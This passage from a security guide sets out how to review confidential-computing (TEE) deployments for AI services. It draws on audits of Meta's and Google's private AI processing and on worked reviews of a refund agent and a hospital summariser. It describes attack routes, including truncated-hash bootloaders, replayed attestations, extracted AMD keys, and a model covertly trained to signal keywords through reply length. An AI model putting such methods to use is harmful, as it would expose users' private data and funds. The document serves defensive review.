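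**Control.** An engineer compiled the bootloader by hand and stored it where a single developer could replace it. Hess and colleagues describe an attack in which the replacement compares only the first 4 bytes of the kernel's 32-byte hash. Finding a malicious startup file that matches those 4 bytes takes about 2³² (4.3 billion) attempts on average, which an ordinary computer can make in less than a day. Matching all 32 bytes would take about 2²⁵⁶. The auditors recommended that one engineer from each of two independent teams approve every published measurement.

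The WhatsApp app also accepted measurements from any of Meta's public logs, including test logs that nobody monitored. An insider could have used a test log to approve a malicious image.

**Firmware.** The app originally took the firmware version from the attestation report, where compromised firmware can write any number. It now compares that number with the version in AMD's certificate for the signing key, which the firmware cannot change.

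**Freshness and binding.** Meta's attestation report originally contained no random value from the app, so someone who extracted a connection key once, even from a machine at home, could have impersonated the service from then on. Meta now ties each report to a single connection.

The list of approved software needs an expiry date too. Bakos Lang and colleagues found that the app would accept an old image with known flaws indefinitely. Meta set a 90-day limit and the auditors marked the finding as fixed, although they mention that about one week is common for certificates. Ninety days seems long for a version with a serious flaw, unless the team can also revoke that version.

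A review should check how the system handles failures. When Hess and colleagues altered a file so that its hash no longer matched, the checking program reported an error. The main service started anyway, because the settings required the check to run first but not to pass. Trail of Bits writes that tests with malicious inputs and misbehaving components could have caught many of the faults found in the audit.

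**Logs and support.** A review should cover the client app's logs as well as the server, where much of the effort in a TEE design goes. The WhatsApp app could log a server's response when an error occurred, and Meta's engineers could read those logs, some of which Meta kept for 90 days. Meta has left this finding open and relies on code review to prevent sensitive logging.

**Custody.** Signing keys that researchers extracted from AMD processors are freely available online, and the app would have accepted a report signed with one of them. Meta now publishes a list of its authorised machines in an outside log. Hess and colleagues consider this only a partial fix and say that a verifier must read the chip's identity from AMD's certificate, because the copy in the report is not sufficient.

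The two companies often rated the same or closely related faults differently:

| Fault | Hess and colleagues | Bakos Lang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unmeasured settings | High | Low |
| Firmware version not checked against the certificate | High | Low |
| Machines outside Meta's control could pass | High | Low |
| GPU attestation not verified | High | Not listed |
| Old images accepted indefinitely | Informational | Medium |
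| Meta could give one user a unique key and so recognise that user's requests | Medium | Medium |

Both teams examined the same file, but Bakos Lang and colleagues treated it mainly as a list of network addresses that someone could change without detection, while Hess and colleagues looked for the most harmful thing it could contain. Their assumptions about insiders also differed. Hess and colleagues assumed persistent attacks by staff with physical access, while Bakos Lang and colleagues judged hardware attacks infeasible as long as the public logs included machine identities.

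A hospital should therefore read the audit's findings rather than rely on a supplier's statement that the audit found nothing serious. It should also check which fixes are complete. According to the full report on Private Processing, Meta had only partly resolved two of the eight high-severity findings: the one on machine identities and another on outsiders being unable to rebuild the software from source.

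An audit may also be most of the evidence a user has. Google describes an external auditor's validation as the basis for trusting the first release of Private AI Compute, and promises deeper independent verification later. The auditor, NCC Group (2025), judged its coverage reasonable but noted limits for a few components, in sections that cover crash dumps and outbound calls, among other topics. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the auditor also found a timing leak in the relay that hides users' addresses, and that the leak could identify users under certain conditions. Google rated the risk low because traffic from many users makes the timing hard to interpret.

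### Published guidance

In *Agentic AI Security is moving fast. Here's where to start*, a post for the Confidential Computing Consortium, Martinez writes that the industry still needs open, vendor-neutral guidance to help organisations validate their designs. Existing documents cover parts of a review.

Bartock and colleagues suggest in their draft for NIST that a release policy might require an approved version of the model, current firmware and verified hardware. These conditions match the checks on late loading, firmware and custody. The release policy in their demonstration would be enough to make it fail the review. The draft is about releasing a key to a model, so it is little help with what an agent does after it receives a credential.

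The Confidential Computing Consortium addresses agents directly in its reply to NIST. It recommends tying each agent's identity to the code it is running and to a policy on what it may do. It also warns of three practical problems:

- Protocols that combine attestation with an encrypted connection vary in quality, and some have known replay, relay and diversion attacks. Reviewers should test the connection even if the supplier calls it attested.
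- Some tool servers install packages when they start, and some package managers do not require signatures. Malicious code could then enter after measurement.
- Many monitoring products inspect a program's memory from outside, which a TEE prevents. The team needs a replacement before launch, or it may not notice an intruder.

Two of the consortium's recommendations need qualification. It proposes that payment agents keep their keys in hardware security modules or TEEs validated under FIPS 140-3, a US standard for cryptographic modules. That validation covers how keys are handled but not the refund rules. The consortium also says that running tool servers in TEEs prevents attackers from poisoning the tools, but this is true only if the attacker has to replace the server's code.

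Pattern Labs and Anthropic provide the most useful list for the key service. They warn that leaving a retired version in the release policy invites "bring your own vulnerable enclave" attacks. They recommend logging every use of the key service. For an especially dangerous model, they suggest keeping the service offline except when a server has to load the weights. The retailer could not keep its key service offline, because its software may need the payment key whenever it restarts.

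The review should also check for side channels. Hess and colleagues point out that an insider could train a summariser to give much longer answers whenever certain keywords appear. Anyone watching the network could then recognise those conversations from the size of the encrypted replies. Meta does not yet hide the length of its replies, so a hospital with a similar service should ask for replies to be padded.

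### Reviewing the refund agent

Suppose the retailer presents this design. The agent runs in an SEV-SNP virtual machine on a first-generation (Milan) server at a small hosting company. Its payment key can refund any order and send money to any bank account. The key service releases the key to any workload with a valid, fresh report showing the measurement c91f. The agent downloads the payment provider's web address from a configuration server, along with its system prompt, which contains the 50-dollar refund limit. It sends full copies of its requests to an outside logging service. If the key service is down, the agent reads a spare key from an unencrypted file. One administrator manages the whole system.

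Freshness is the only part of the attestation that the reviewers can approve. They block the launch for these reasons:

| Check | Finding | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Agent limits | The limit exists only in the prompt, and the key can pay anyone | Get a key that can only refund the original card, and enforce the limits in a proxy |
| Late loading | Whoever controls the configuration server can have the agent send its key to another address | Build the provider's address into the proxy's measured image |
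| Control | One administrator can approve a program that steals the key | Require two people for each change and alert a third |
| Debug access and firmware | The policy checks neither | Require debug off and a minimum version confirmed by AMD's certificate |
| Logs and support | The logging service has copies of the key | Log only the order, amount and decision, and replace the key |
| Failure | The agent falls back on an unprotected key | Delete the spare key and queue refunds during an outage |
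| Custody | Any genuine AMD chip passes, including Milan chips with extractable root secrets | Use newer processors in a large cloud and require evidence of location |
| Revocation | Nobody has practised cancelling a key or retiring a version | Hold a timed drill before launch and every three months |

The retailer should first narrow the key's permissions, which helps even if an attacker breaks the TEE, and then reconsider whether it needs a TEE. A thief with the narrowed key could return money only to people who had paid, but might still refund every recent order. If the retailer has $300,000 of refundable orders and the provider sets no daily limit, a thief who sends one $35 refund a second would get through them in under two and a half hours. Most of the money would go to innocent customers, but the retailer would still lose it, so a TEE for the key seems worthwhile. If the provider could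 enforce a limit of $2,000 a day, the retailer could reasonably do without the TEE.

In the corrected design, only the proxy runs in a TEE and holds the payment key. The agent can run in an ordinary virtual machine. An operator who altered the agent could request refunds, but the proxy would still apply its limits. The operator and the company that hosts the model could also read the complaints, so the retailer needs suitable contracts with both.

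A second review finds two remaining faults. The proxy looks up the price of each order in a database on an ordinary server, where the cloud operator could change a $35 price to $2,000. It also stores the day's refund total on a disk, and the operator could reset the total by restoring an older copy. The retailer can fix both faults by having the proxy get the original charge and the day's refunds from the payment provider, whose records the operator cannot change.

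Before launch, the reviewers try seven things that should fail:

1. A 2,000-dollar refund for the 35-dollar kettle.
2. A 35-dollar refund to a different card.
3. A second refund for an order that the retailer has already refunded in full.
4. A request for the payment key from a debug copy of the proxy.
5. The same request with a report saved last week.
6. The same request from a retired version of the proxy.
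7. A refund that takes the day's total above 2,000 dollars, after someone has restored yesterday's disk.

The reviewers also run the revocation drill. If staff need three hours to notice a series of fraudulent refunds and 40 minutes to stop the proxy, the loss through the proxy is at most $2,000, or $4,000 if the period includes midnight. They can approve the launch if the retailer accepts that loss.

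### Reviewing the hospital's endpoint

Suppose a supplier offers the hospital a summariser that runs on a large cloud, in a TDX virtual machine with one confidential NVIDIA GPU. The hospital wants to hide its notes from the cloud company's administrators and from anyone who takes over their accounts. The notes already go to an outside server, so a TEE would be an improvement.

| Check | What the review finds | Decision |
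|---|---|---|
| Boundary | A traced note stays encrypted until it is inside the TEE | Pass |
| Late loading | The software checks the model's hash but not the system prompt's | Block until it checks both |
| Control | Two teams approve each release, and outsiders can rebuild it from source | Pass |
| Debug access and firmware | The client refuses a debug copy and an old version | Pass |
| Freshness and binding | The client refuses a replayed and a relayed report | Pass |
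| Client verification | The supplier's gateway checks the attestation and tells the client that it passed | Block until the hospital's client checks it |
| GPU | The GPU's report is tied to the processor's | Pass, but check again if the supplier adds GPUs |
| Failure | After a timeout, the client sends the note to an ordinary server | Block until it shows the doctor the original note instead |
| Logs and support | A made-up patient's name appears in the client's error reports | Block until the supplier removes note text from them |
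| Custody | The client accepts only listed chips in the cloud company's buildings | Pass |
| Revocation | Retired versions remain valid for 90 days | Block until the supplier can revoke one within a day |
| Side channels | The host can infer words from the way the software splits text | Block until the supplier fixes the lookup or the hospital splits the text itself |
| Agent limits | The model has no tools, credentials or internet access | Pass |

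The supplier can fix all six blocking faults in software. The hospital cannot run most of these tests on a live service, so its contract should require a test endpoint that runs the same software on invented notes. The contract should also require notice of any new model, GPU arrangement or outside connection, so that the hospital can repeat the affected checks before it sends real notes.
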